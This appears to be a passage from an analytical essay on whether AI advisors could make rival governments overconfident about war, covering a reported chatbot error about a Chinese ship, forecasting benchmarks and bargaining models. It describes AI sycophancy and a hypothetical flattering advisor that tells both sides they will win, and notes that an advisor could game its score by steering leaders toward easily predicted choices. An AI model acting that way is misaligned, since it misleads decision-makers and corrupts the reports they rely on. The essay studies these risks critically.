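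*AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (Israel National News, 2026) summarizes CNN's account of the incident. US Special Operations Command Pacific had intelligence about the ship's manifest, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error.

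The evidence came to look more reliable during this sequence, though it never got any stronger. The analyst could have asked where the chatbot's answer came from. The officials read a finished report in the usual format, which Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it removed the signs that might have prompted someone to check. Business Today states that commanders authorised the interception because they trusted the formatting, but the other accounts do not describe the commanders' reasoning.

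In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating (2026) that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that CNN's sources also described pressure to work faster, a lack of common standards for checking AI output, and younger analysts who trusted the tools too readily.

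The story rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Keating adds that it is not publicly known how officials discovered the mistake. Only one source said the report "almost started a war", and a boarding might not have led to one. People did catch the mistake, though only just in time.

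The incident is good evidence of misplaced trust, but not of mutual optimism. The chatbot made a false claim about cargo, and no account suggests that it made anyone expect to win a war with China. The story also involves no Chinese estimate.

A reported exchange between President Trump and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, is closer to an example of optimism. Hohmann, in *Trump and AI*, quotes an AFP report that Trump, meeting with Musk in December 2025, asked Grok how Venezuelans might react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that many would welcome his fall, which was an encouraging forecast of how an operation would go. American forces seized Maduro weeks later. But the account is second-hand, and AFP found no evidence that the chatbot determined the decision.

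### Human advisors shade the truth too

A leader who didn't consult an AI advisor would consult people, and people have their own reasons to give good news. Officers want promotions and funding for their plans. Ministers who have backed a tough line in public want to hear that it will work. The leader may want a confident assessment too, to win over a reluctant cabinet or an ally.

Small distortions add up as an assessment moves up a hierarchy. If the true chance of victory is 0.5 and three layers of officials each add 0.05, the leader hears 0.65. If the same thing happens in the rival's government, the two leaders' estimates sum to 1.3, so excess optimism is 0.3 even though no official added more than 0.05.

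Saddam Hussein's Iraq is an extreme example. *The Iraqi Perspectives Report* (Woods et al., 2006), based on captured documents and interviews with Iraqi commanders, found that officials routinely lied to Saddam about the state of his forces because bad news could endanger whoever brought it. He went into the 2003 war with a badly distorted picture of his own army.

An AI advisor has no career to protect and cannot fear prison. A leader could question it in private, order it to argue the enemy's case, and give it field reports before officials had made them sound more favorable. For a ruler surrounded by frightened subordinates, even a mediocre AI advisor might be an improvement.

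That advantage depends on what the system reads and who handles it. If officials have slanted the reports, the advisor will base its forecast on them. Yarhi-Milo (2026), a political scientist who studies crisis decisions, warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis."

Leaders can partly correct for bias in advisors whose motives they know. Suppose a general who has spent years preparing an invasion gives it a 0.7 chance of success. A prime minister who knows the general's hopes might lower that to 0.6. If an AI advisor gives the same figure, the prime minister may leave it at 0.7, because a machine seems to have nothing to gain. If both governments reason this way, their estimates add up to 1.4 instead of 1.2, so excess optimism is 0.4 instead of 0.2. Rathje's participants thought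 agreeable chatbots were unbiased, which gives some reason to expect this mistake.

A single number can also hide disagreement that a leader ought to see. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarizes an essay about the night in 2011 when Barack Obama asked his advisers whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. They gave different answers based on much the same evidence. The essay describes a hypothetical AI system that combines their views into a probability of 63.7%, which looks more precise but no longer shows that they disagreed or why.

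The same essay warns that the CIA, the State Department and the armed services will probably all use the same models. Suppose a president who starts from even odds receives a 70% forecast of victory from each of three agencies. If the forecasts rest on independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds by 7/3, which brings them to almost 13 to 1, or a 93% chance. But if all three agencies put the same data into the same model, the president has in effect heard one forecast three times and should stay at 70%. If two rival leaders both treated such forecasts as independent, their excess optimism would be 0.85, rather than the 0.4 that their advisors' forecasts imply.

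Human staffs can also share a mistake, but they are more likely to include someone who objects, and governments may be tempted to do without those people. The economist Jason Furman suggested that the president's Council of Economic Advisers could use AI in place of about twenty staff economists, and later settled on keeping a skeleton staff. A former White House economist replies in Mint's *AI advising the White House?* that staff on loan from universities and other agencies have less to lose by saying no and say it more often than political appointees, while AI models tend not to call out bad ideas. That is one insider's experience of economic policy, but a defence ministry that replaced its junior analysts with AI could lose the same kind of dissent.

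### Autocracies and democracies

The Iraqi example suggests that democracies should be better protected, since an official who contradicts an elected leader risks being fired rather than killed. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam (2002) argued in *Democracies at War* that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully because they lose office if defeated and because open debate exposes bad plans. Since 1816, democracies had won more than 90% of the wars they started, compared with about 60% for dictatorships. However, democracies had started only about fifteen wars, and win rates do not measure what either side expected beforehand.

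Democracies already scrutinize leaders' use of AI, but mostly after the fact. The Business Times reports that Lee Jae-myung faced an outcry after he wrote that he had checked a point with Google's Gemini to rebut his critics. In a letter dated 28 October 2026, two senior Democrats in the US Congress demanded that Trump preserve records of official exchanges with chatbots, according to the AFP report in Hohmann's newsletter. The letter came ten months after the reported conversation about Venezuela, and CNN's story about the Chinese ship appeared several months after the event. Such exposure may make the next leader more careful, but in a fast and secret crisis it cannot correct a forecast before the leader acts on it.

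Some autocracies are at least aware of the problem. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reported that the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces called for action against AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, which it called a "severe threat". A military with this concern may test its models for sycophancy, but an officer may not feel free to report that the leader's preferred system failed.

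An autocrat who wanted honest advice could gain more from AI than a democratic leader, who can already hear dissent from people. But an autocrat could also demand a system that never contradicted the official view, and the engineers would have the same reasons to obey as the generals. No study has compared how the two kinds of government use AI advisors, so this argument rests on what is known about human advisors.

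### Would distrust or training keep reliance in bounds?

Some research suggests that leaders would be too wary of AI to be misled by it. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier findings that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise, and few decisions have higher stakes than war. If leaders on both sides distrusted their AI advisors, they would give the advice less weight, and their excess optimism would fall.

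Distrust of AI advisors would not prevent overconfidence if it were selective. A leader who accepts favourable forecasts as expert confirmation but dismisses unfavourable ones as machine error will become too optimistic even with an unbiased advisor. Rathje found that people see bias mainly in a chatbot that challenges them, which makes this pattern plausible.

Training is the more common proposal. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel to understand the limits of these systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point results give this approach some support. Kahn and colleagues suggest that similar education could help other parts of the armed forces, but warn that standing orders to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies could undo its effect.

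A dispute about Israel's targeting system Lavender shows how hard it can be to separate a user's bias from an institution's rules. According to Keating, the magazine *+972* reported that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, better training for operators would have changed little.

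Over time, relying on AI could also weaken the judgement needed to question it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and that deferring to AI erodes it. Their argument is theoretical, and testing it would take a study lasting many years. If they are right, training would have to preserve officers' own skills as well as teach them the machine's limits. The West Point cadets had an easier lesson, since they practised identifying five aircraft and found out each time whether they were right.

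## What happens when neither side can check its advisor's accuracy?

Unlike the West Point cadets, a government that asks an AI advisor about a war gets no quick feedback. It cannot easily learn how often the advisor's forecasts are right (true accuracy), so it has to rely on how often it thinks they are right (believed accuracy). If two rivals each trust their own advisor and doubt the other's, both can expect to win even after learning the other advisor's forecast.

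### Why war forecasts are hard to check

Wars are rare. By Reiter and Stam's count, democracies had started only about fifteen in nearly two centuries. Suppose a government had five past war forecasts from its advisor and all five were right. An advisor that is right 90% of the time would produce that record 59% of the time, but one that is right 70% of the time would still produce it 17% of the time. The record would be encouraging, but it could not rule out the less accurate advisor.

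A short record also rules out a common correction, which is to adjust an AI system's stated probabilities to fit its past results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that AI systems forecast slightly better after developers make this adjustment. But it requires many questions with known answers, and wars provide very few.

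A government also cannot simply test its advisor on old wars, because a language model's training data includes how they ended. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that models cannot ignore what they already know, and gives this as a reason to doubt several claims of superhuman forecasting. It also cites a test in which models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. An advisor's good record on earlier wars could become a poor guide just as quickly if new weapons changed how armies fight.

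Much of the evidence is also secret. An evaluator can't judge whether a forecast was reasonable without knowing what both sides were hiding, and neither side will reveal that while it expects to fight.

A forecast can also change the event it describes. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of an epidemic. Suppose a large outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and the government imposes distancing only when a forecaster puts the chance of an outbreak above one half. A high forecast then prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it, so no single forecast can be right. A conditional forecast ("many cases without distancing, few with it") is right whatever the government does, but the government can check only the half about the policy it chose.

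"Who would win if we fought?" is also a conditional question. If the answer is discouraging and the leader makes concessions instead, nobody learns whether it was correct. Boeken and colleagues prove that when a forecast influences the result, the usual scoring methods cannot, in general, ensure that the correct forecast earns the best score. An advisor scored only on the path the leader takes could raise its score by steering the leader towards whichever path is easier to predict.

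### What AI forecasters have shown so far

AI systems do have a record on other questions, and it has improved quickly. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters ahead by about a year of AI progress and projected that the models would catch up in November 2026. By July 2026, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats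 some of the best human forecasters*.

The forecasting firm Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, which does not describe the work.

The evidence that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters has weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. To compare them with AI forecasts on later questions, it uses a statistical adjustment that it admits grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams forecast better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result. But Metaculus also found that teams of its best human forecasters beat teams of the best AI systems in all four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, mostly by large margins.

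Some of the AI systems' skill may come from relying on other forecasters. ForecastBench shows systems the current betting price on some questions, and Good Judgment notes that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined all 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August. Among those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none reliably did better. Following a good market price is sensible, but no market has access to both sides' war plans, so a system that forecasts well mainly by following prices would lose much of its advantage when forecasting who would win a war.

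The systems' other great advantage is that they search public sources diligently. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, describes the firm's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitoring Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The same diligence would help systems study a rival's budget or published doctrine, but they would not find an undisclosed alliance or a hidden stock of missiles this way.

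AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts the blog consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters.

Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a leader who wants to know what a decision would cause. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 estimated the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage at 62% with a law pausing the training of advanced AI systems and 8% without one. The gap came from the model's assumption that Congress would pass such a law only after a severe shock that would also make a disaster likely, not from a prediction that the law would cause disasters.

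The same trap could produce optimism about war. States usually attack when they have some reason to expect success, so an advisor asked "if we attack, will we win?" may assume that conditions already favour an attack. States that started wars before 1900 won more than 70% of the time, but that figure would be too high for a government whose only reason to attack was the forecast. FutureSearch recommends telling the model that it is advising someone who is about to decide, but offers no controlled test of this remedy. Astral Codex Ten describes a better experiment, in which the Forecasting Research Institute uses a computer strategy game because researchers can replay the same position with one decision changed.

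AI systems also struggle when the effect of a decision is counterintuitive. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the effects of real policies. They answered 98.7% of the simpler one-sided questions correctly, but only 69.3% of the two-sided ones, where they had to predict the direction of the effect. On a few surprising cases, such as fines for parents who collect children late from daycare, accuracy fell to about 39%. An attack that strengthens the enemy's will to resist is similarly counterintuitive.

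*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports the test closest to a war council's problem. It gave models the news published before each of eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, as the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The models had finished training before the war began, so they could not have learned the outcomes in training. They reasoned well about military build-ups, incentives and material limits, and were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving several governments.

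The models' answers could depend on the question. On the eve of the war, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash described American strikes as imminent, but when asked separately whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, they gave that path relatively high odds too. A staff could therefore get a hawkish or a dovish picture from the same system on the same day without noticing the conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent.

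The models also expected rapid containment at first, then moved towards a longer, more entrenched war as the news came in. This evidence comes from one war, and Li and colleagues stress that their questions are not a conventional benchmark, since an event that had not happened by their cutoff could still happen later. But expecting a short war is the kind of error that makes war look less destructive. In their questions about the war's outbreak and spread, they asked who would strike, retaliate or join, not who would win.

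### Can anyone forecast "success"?

Better data might not solve the problem if a war has no agreed definition of success. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, raises this objection using the just war tradition, a body of thought about when war is morally permissible. One principle is that a state should not go to war without a "reasonable prospect of success". Applying it seems to call for a numerical estimate, which an AI advisor can supply.

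Renic argues that the number would mean little, because success differs from war to war and can change during one. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. If each past war had its own standard of success, a system that looks for patterns across wars may be comparing unlike things.

An accurate forecast of military victory can also be a poor guide to a war's political outcome. Renic thinks an AI advisor would surely have predicted NATO's victory over Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya in 2011. But the country then fell apart politically. In Vietnam, American leaders relied on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics and underestimated their enemy's will to keep fighting.

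Renic also doubts that anyone can put a percentage on a war's outcome when it depends on morale, will and luck. This objection is weaker. Elections also depend on mood and chance, and forecasters still give useful probabilities for them, because a probability allows for luck. Wars are hard to forecast because a rival's morale is hard to observe before the fighting, and few comparable wars exist to show how much it matters. Human experts have the same problem, as Renic acknowledges when he cites forecasts of a quick Russian victory in 2022. His case would show only that accuracy is hard to establish for both AI advisors and generals, not that the AI is worse.

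Renic also warns that governments will trust AI advisors too much, and he worries even more that relying on them will stifle leaders' moral and political judgement. Whether too much trust produces mutual optimism also depends on how much each side trusts the other's advisor.

### A model with two advisors

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. Countries A and B dispute a good. Each is equally likely to be the stronger, and the stronger would win a war. Each consults its own AI advisor, which correctly predicts the winner 70% of the time. The advisors' errors are independent.

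Suppose A is the stronger side. In 70% of cases A's advisor correctly forecasts that A will win, and in 30% B's advisor wrongly forecasts that B will win. If the advisors' errors are independent, both happen in 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of cases. The same is true if B is stronger, so in 21% of all crises both leaders hear that they will win. In another 21% both hear that they will lose, and in the remaining 58% the advisors name the same winner.

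A leader who heard only one advisor's favourable forecast and knew that advisor's accuracy would put the chance of victory at 0.7. If both leaders did this, excess optimism would be 0.4. But if each also learns the other's forecast, perhaps by inferring it from the rival's refusal to back down, and both know that the advisors are equally accurate, the two forecasts cancel out. Each leader then returns to a chance of one half, and they can settle.

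Suppose each leader believes their own advisor is right 90% of the time and the rival's only 60% of the time. To that leader, their own advisor's forecast gives odds of 9 to 1 for the outcome it names, and the rival's gives odds of 1.5 to 1. If each advisor predicts victory for its own side, the leader divides 9 by 1.5 and gets odds of 6 to 1 in favour of victory. The rival's forecast has lowered the leader's estimated chance of winning only from 0.90 to 0.86. Both leaders reason this way, so their estimates add up to 1.71, and excess optimism is 0.71.

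More generally, let $t$ be a leader's trust in their own advisor and $s$ their trust in the rival's. When both leaders hear that they will win, and both have the same $t$ and $s$, excess optimism is

$$\frac{R-1}{R+1}, \quad \text{where } R = \frac{t/(1-t)}{s/(1-s)}$$

The advisors' true accuracy does not appear in this formula. It determines how often the forecasts conflict, while the leaders' beliefs about accuracy determine how far apart the leaders' estimates are when that happens. This disagreement about the advisors is a difference in prior beliefs, which Fey and Ramsay's theorem rules out by assumption.

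| Trust in own advisor | Trust in rival's advisor | Each side's estimate of its chance | Excess optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.14 | −0.71 |

If both leaders overrate both advisors equally, as in the first row, the forecasts still cancel out. In the third row, each leader judges their own advisor's accuracy correctly but wrongly thinks the rival's advisor is no better than a coin toss. This mistake prevents a settlement whenever war would cost the two sides less than 40% of what is at stake.

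The last row shows the opposite bias. One founder of Preseen said in the Hürriyet Daily News article that he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems. If leaders on both sides feared that the other had better systems, contradictory forecasts would make both pessimistic and leave a very wide bargaining range.

Nobody has published evidence on how governments rate each other's AI advisors. A government has some reason to trust its own more, since it can read the test results and question the developers but knows the rival's system mostly by reputation. It may also suspect that the rival's officials have built a system to please their leader.

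### Why fighting would not correct the mistake

In this model, leaders would learn almost nothing from wars about how accurate their advisors are. Suppose the two sides fight only when each side's advisor predicts victory for that side. One advisor is then wrong in every war. Over many wars, two equally accurate advisors would each be right half the time, whether their accuracy across all crises was 70% or 95%. The winner of any single war would also see its advisor's prediction come true, and might trust the advisor more the next time.

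Crises that end peacefully would not reveal an advisor's accuracy either. When both advisors predict the same winner, the predicted loser gives way and no war tests the forecast. If each advisor is right 70% of the time, both are wrong in 9% of all crises, which is about 16% of the crises in which they agree. In those cases the side that gave way would have won a war, but neither side would find out.

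### Better advisors and flattering ones

Raising true accuracy makes contradictory forecasts much rarer. Both leaders receive favorable forecasts in 21% of crises when accuracy is 70%, 9% when it is 90%, and just under 5% when it is 95%. But if leaders trust better advisors more, the crises where forecasts still contradict each other are harder to settle. Suppose true accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, and each leader's trust in their own advisor rises from 90% to 95%, while trust in the rival's stays at 60%. Excess optimism in those crises then rises from 0.71 to 0.85.

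Whether more accurate advisors reduce the risk of war depends on how much the two sides would lose by fighting. If their combined losses would equal 30% of the stakes, more accurate advisors reduce the share of crises with no acceptable settlement from 21% to under 5%. If the losses would equal 80%, less accurate advisors never prevent a settlement, but more accurate ones do so in nearly 5% of crises, which makes a few of these wars possible.

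A flattering advisor would do more damage than an equally accurate but unbiased one. Suppose an advisor tells the stronger side, correctly, that it will win in 95% of crises, but also tells the weaker side that it will win in half of them. Both sides are then told they will win in 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48%, of crises, although the advisor is right 72.5% of the time on average. An unbiased advisor with the same accuracy would tell both sides they will win in only 20% of crises. Even a government that knew its advisor's overall accuracy could therefore badly misjudge the danger.

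Leaders who knew about the flattery could allow for it. A favourable forecast from this advisor should raise a leader's estimated chance of victory from 0.5 to only about 0.66, and if both leaders knew that the other had one too, their estimates should return to 0.5. Briefing copies of the system for opposite sides and comparing their forecasts could reveal the flattery without a war. Consistent forecasts would not show that the advisor was accurate, because both could be wrong.

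### How much depends on the assumptions?

Assuming independent errors probably overstates how often the advisors' forecasts clash, at least on ordinary questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compared two companies' AI forecasters. One gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and the other gave 8.8%. For a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, they gave 1% and 2.2%. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, developers who combine several models make a point of including ones whose errors differ, which suggests that many models tend to make the same mistakes.

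If both advisors relied on the same analysis in half of all crises and named the same winner, the rate at which both governments are told they will win would fall from 21% to 10.5%. But the companies' systems were answering the same neutral question from public information, whereas rival governments would give their advisors different secrets. If the two advisors were never wrong at the same time, the rate would rise to 30%.

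Mutual optimism can persist even when the two sides are not evenly matched. Suppose both governments know before consulting their advisors that A is the stronger side in 80% of such crises. Both advisors still give their own side good news as often as before, because that depends only on the advisors' errors. When this happens, and each government has 90% trust in its own advisor and 60% in its rival's, A puts its chance of being stronger at 0.96 and B puts its own at 0.60. Excess optimism is 0.56, lower than the 0.71 in the even contest but still high enough to block many settlements.

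Advisors can also mislead leaders when a war has more than two possible outcomes. Suppose each side has a 30% chance of outright victory, and there is a 40% chance of a stalemate that both governments would call a success. Two accurate advisors would each report a 70% chance of success. If a stalemate would divide the good equally, each side should expect to end up with half of it, and there is no excess optimism. But two leaders who took 70% as their chance of winning everything would demand far too much. Renic's point about the meaning of success therefore matters even when the forecasts are correct.

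Finally, the model assumes that leaders act on their advisors' forecasts, which the Astral Codex Ten post gives some reason to doubt. Its author supports the AI treaty that the two systems thought so unlikely, and admits that he dismissed their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views. Telling the Future argues that a single probability is hard for leaders to use anyway, because they also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. If each leader gave the advisors' combined forecast of 0.86 only as much weight as a prior belief that the odds were even, both would put their chances of winning at 0.68. Excess optimism would fall by half, to 0.36, and the two sides could settle if they expected the combined cost of war to exceed that.

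## Could AI advisors bring rivals' estimates closer together instead?

In the invented model, more accurate advisors made contradictory forecasts much rarer. One hopeful argument is that if advisors became accurate enough to give each government the true odds of a war, the two would agree on those odds and could settle.

### The case for convergence

This can work even with imperfect forecasts. Suppose both governments adopt their advisors' estimates, and each estimate is within 0.05 of that side's true chance of victory. Excess optimism is then at most 0.1, so a deal exists whenever the two sides expect a war to cost them a combined total of more than a tenth of what is at stake. The officials Friedman studied were off by much more than 0.05.

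A leader could also ask an AI advisor to plan the war from the rival's point of view every morning, at almost no cost, and compare the result with their own staff's plan. Two rivals might consult the same system. If both trusted it, neither would have a reason to dismiss the other's forecast. If their estimates differed because each side held secrets, both could give those secrets to a system run by a neutral third party, which would report only the odds.

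AI might also make settlements easier to write and police. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a forum post based on a summer research project at Stanford, predicts cheap real-time monitoring of treaties, better suggestions for side payments, and short agreements that governments review often. Its author doubts these benefits would come quickly, because international institutions are clumsy and their officials gain little by reforming them.

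Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that AI could end the "Thucydides trap", in which a declining state attacks a rising one because it cannot trust the rising state's promises. Citizens can make binding contracts because their state punishes whoever breaks them, but nothing enforces contracts between rival powers. A powerful AI system in control of weapons might do so if it reliably followed fixed rules that both sides had agreed to. In the earlier two-round example, B could then have made a binding promise to keep to the 0.8 to 0.2 split tomorrow, and A would have had no reason to attack.

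Such an enforcer would remove a cause of war that better forecasts don't address. But it would have to be far more capable than an advisor, and both governments would have to trust it with their weapons. Inspecting a model's parameters doesn't by itself show how it will behave. If AI were changing the balance of power quickly, a government might also attack before anyone had built the enforcer.

### What satellites and cannons showed

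No government is known to have tried any of this. The closest historical evidence comes from reconnaissance satellites, which also gave rivals a better view of each other. The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke compared satellite ownership with records of militarised disputes from 1950 to 2010. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they report that other countries were significantly less likely to attack satellite owners in major disputes, even after controlling for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. A more limited test of commercial satellite images, which they describe in Good Authority, suggested the same, but the data covered only about a decade in which such images were widely available.

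Few countries had satellites for most of this period, and the superpowers that got them first gave others plenty of other reasons not to attack, so the effect of satellites is hard to isolate. Statistical controls reduce this problem but don't remove it. The study also measured attacks rather than beliefs, so it cannot show that rivals with satellites agreed more closely about who would win.

Early and Gartzke think satellites prevent wars mainly by spoiling surprise attacks. They add that, unlike most spying, satellites can work in the open. If a spy finds a gap in the enemy's defences, revealing it in negotiations would let the enemy close it, so a state is tempted to save the secret for an attack. Satellites are hard to hide from or disable, so they lose little of their usefulness when everyone knows about them. They argue that when everyone can see a military advantage, the weaker side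 usually makes concessions.

An AI advisor's forecast is more like a spy's secret than a photograph, because the rival doesn't know the forecast and would have little reason to believe a government that announced it. Two governments that look at a photograph of a tank column see the same tanks and can check the picture against other evidence, but neither can check a 70% chance of victory that way.

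Russia's build-up around Ukraine showed the limits of openness. Just before the 2022 invasion, Early and Gartzke wrote that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine and that the size of the force it would need "could give Putin pause", though they noted that satellites show what a government is doing but not why. Russia invaded anyway. Satellite images had not shown how badly its army would perform or how hard Ukraine would fight. Afterwards, Gartzke and Early argued that satellites still made aggression less useful because Ukrainian soldiers knew where Russia was preparing to strike.

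Direct evidence that shared information reduces fighting comes from fifteenth-century Europe. By the 1440s improved cannons could break down city walls, but many Europeans still thought their walls were safe. In 1453 Ottoman guns breached the walls of Constantinople, the most sophisticated fortifications in Europe. Detailed news of this spread slowly and reached places near the city years before distant ones. *Learning When to Fight* (Tchaouchev, 2025) uses this delay to compare how the number of sieges changed in nearer and more distant regions, based on records of 357 sieges in Western and Central Europe between 1443 and 1463. In the decade after 1453, a region one standard deviation closer to Constantinople, measured by transport cost, had about one fewer siege on average. The difference was largest at first and faded as the news reached everyone.

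Tchaouchev argues that defenders who learned what cannons could do were more willing to surrender on terms. He checked whether European rulers uniting against the Ottomans could explain the pattern instead, and concluded that it did not. Nobody recorded the besieged towns' estimates of their chances, so the change in beliefs is an inference, though he supports it with contemporary accounts. Fighting fell even though the news helped attackers, as the bargaining model predicts when both sides recognise that advantage.

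### A forecast that only one side sees

Both sides could see Constantinople's walls fall, but governments would keep their AI advisors' forecasts secret, and secret information can lead to war even when it is accurate. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) model this in a paper also titled *Learning When to Fight*. One state makes a single offer to another, which may first spend resources to learn its own strength in private, for example through secret exercises.

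For an example that fits their model, suppose A makes an offer to B. B's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and war would cost each side 0.1. B can consult a perfect AI advisor, which would report B's exact chance.

| Who knows B's chance of winning | A's best offer to B | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.4 | 0 |
| Only B | 0.3 | 2/3 |
| Both sides | B's chance minus 0.1 | 0 |
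| Neither side, but A thinks B knows | 0.3 | 1 |

If neither side knows B's chance of winning, both put it at 0.5, and B accepts a share of 0.4. If only B knows, A could guarantee peace by offering 0.7, but would keep only 0.3. A does better by offering 0.3, which gives it 0.43 on average. B accepts that offer if its chance of winning is at most 0.4 and fights otherwise. An advisor that accurately tells only B its chance of winning therefore raises the probability of war from zero to two-thirds.

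B still has a reason to keep the forecast to itself. It gets 0.43 on average if only it knows the forecast, compared with 0.40 if it shows A the forecast or never asks for one. B's secrecy lowers A's average from 0.60 to 0.43.

In the last row, A assumes that B has a reliable advisor, but B does not. B therefore puts its chance of winning at 0.5 and refuses an offer that a weak, well-informed B would have accepted. Gibilisco and colleagues find that the risk of war is highest when learning is moderately expensive, because A then cannot tell whether B has learned its strength. Governments that can only guess how good each other's AI advisors are would be in a similar position. Private learning doesn't always make war more likely, though, because a B that learns it is weak may accept a low offer that A was going to make anyway.

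### Why states would keep their secrets

Rivals might try to escape this by sharing what they know, but they often gain from secrecy. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no secrets, invest in arms and then bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war. In a simplified version, if a rival were sure that a state had armed heavily, it would make large concessions, and the state could save money by secretly arming less. If the rival were sure that the state was weak, it would concede little, and the state might gain by secretly arming. Neither expectation can last, so the state does best to be unpredictable.

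This limits what any forecaster can achieve. An AI advisor may detect patterns in a rival's budget that people miss, but it cannot reliably predict a choice that the rival has deliberately made unpredictable. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* therefore predicts that better forecasts will do little for peace between great powers, which could adapt by finding new ways to hide. It predicts a greater benefit when a great power faces a small one that cannot adapt as easily.

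An advisor that could detect hidden weapons programmes might do more good. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) shows that peace prevails in its model when states can see each other's military investments, because the threat of a preventive war deters any large shift in power. If investments can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to arm in secret, and its rival may attack it without firm evidence that it has. But a false alarm from an advisor would also look like evidence, as the report about the Chinese ship did.

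A neutral system that received both sides' secrets would face similar difficulties. Each government would want to exaggerate its strength, so the system would need a way to check their claims. Its answers could also reveal secrets. If China had confidentially declared its 300,000 soldiers in North Korea in 1950, and the system had then sharply lowered its estimate of the American chance of victory, American commanders would probably have looked for the reason.

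The forum post also predicts that governments will run separate "national" services and hold on to conflicting forecasts, as happened when the models behind pandemic policy became political. It says this is more likely when nobody can see how a system reaches its answers. A commenter on the post argued that a dictator may go to war to suppress dissent at home, whatever the odds of victory, in which case accurate advisors on both sides would not prevent the war.

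Some scholars also doubt that governments should want less uncertainty. *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* argues that states are on average more prudent when they are less sure how a war would end. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes an earlier consensus that evenly matched rivals, whose wars are hardest to predict, were more inclined to fight. It criticises that consensus for ignoring other states. If uncertainty makes states cautious, confident forecasts from two rivals' AI advisors could reduce that caution. That would be dangerous if the forecasts contradicted each other. If they agreed, the main harm would be that the weaker side had to concede more.

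### AI as a weapon nobody can measure

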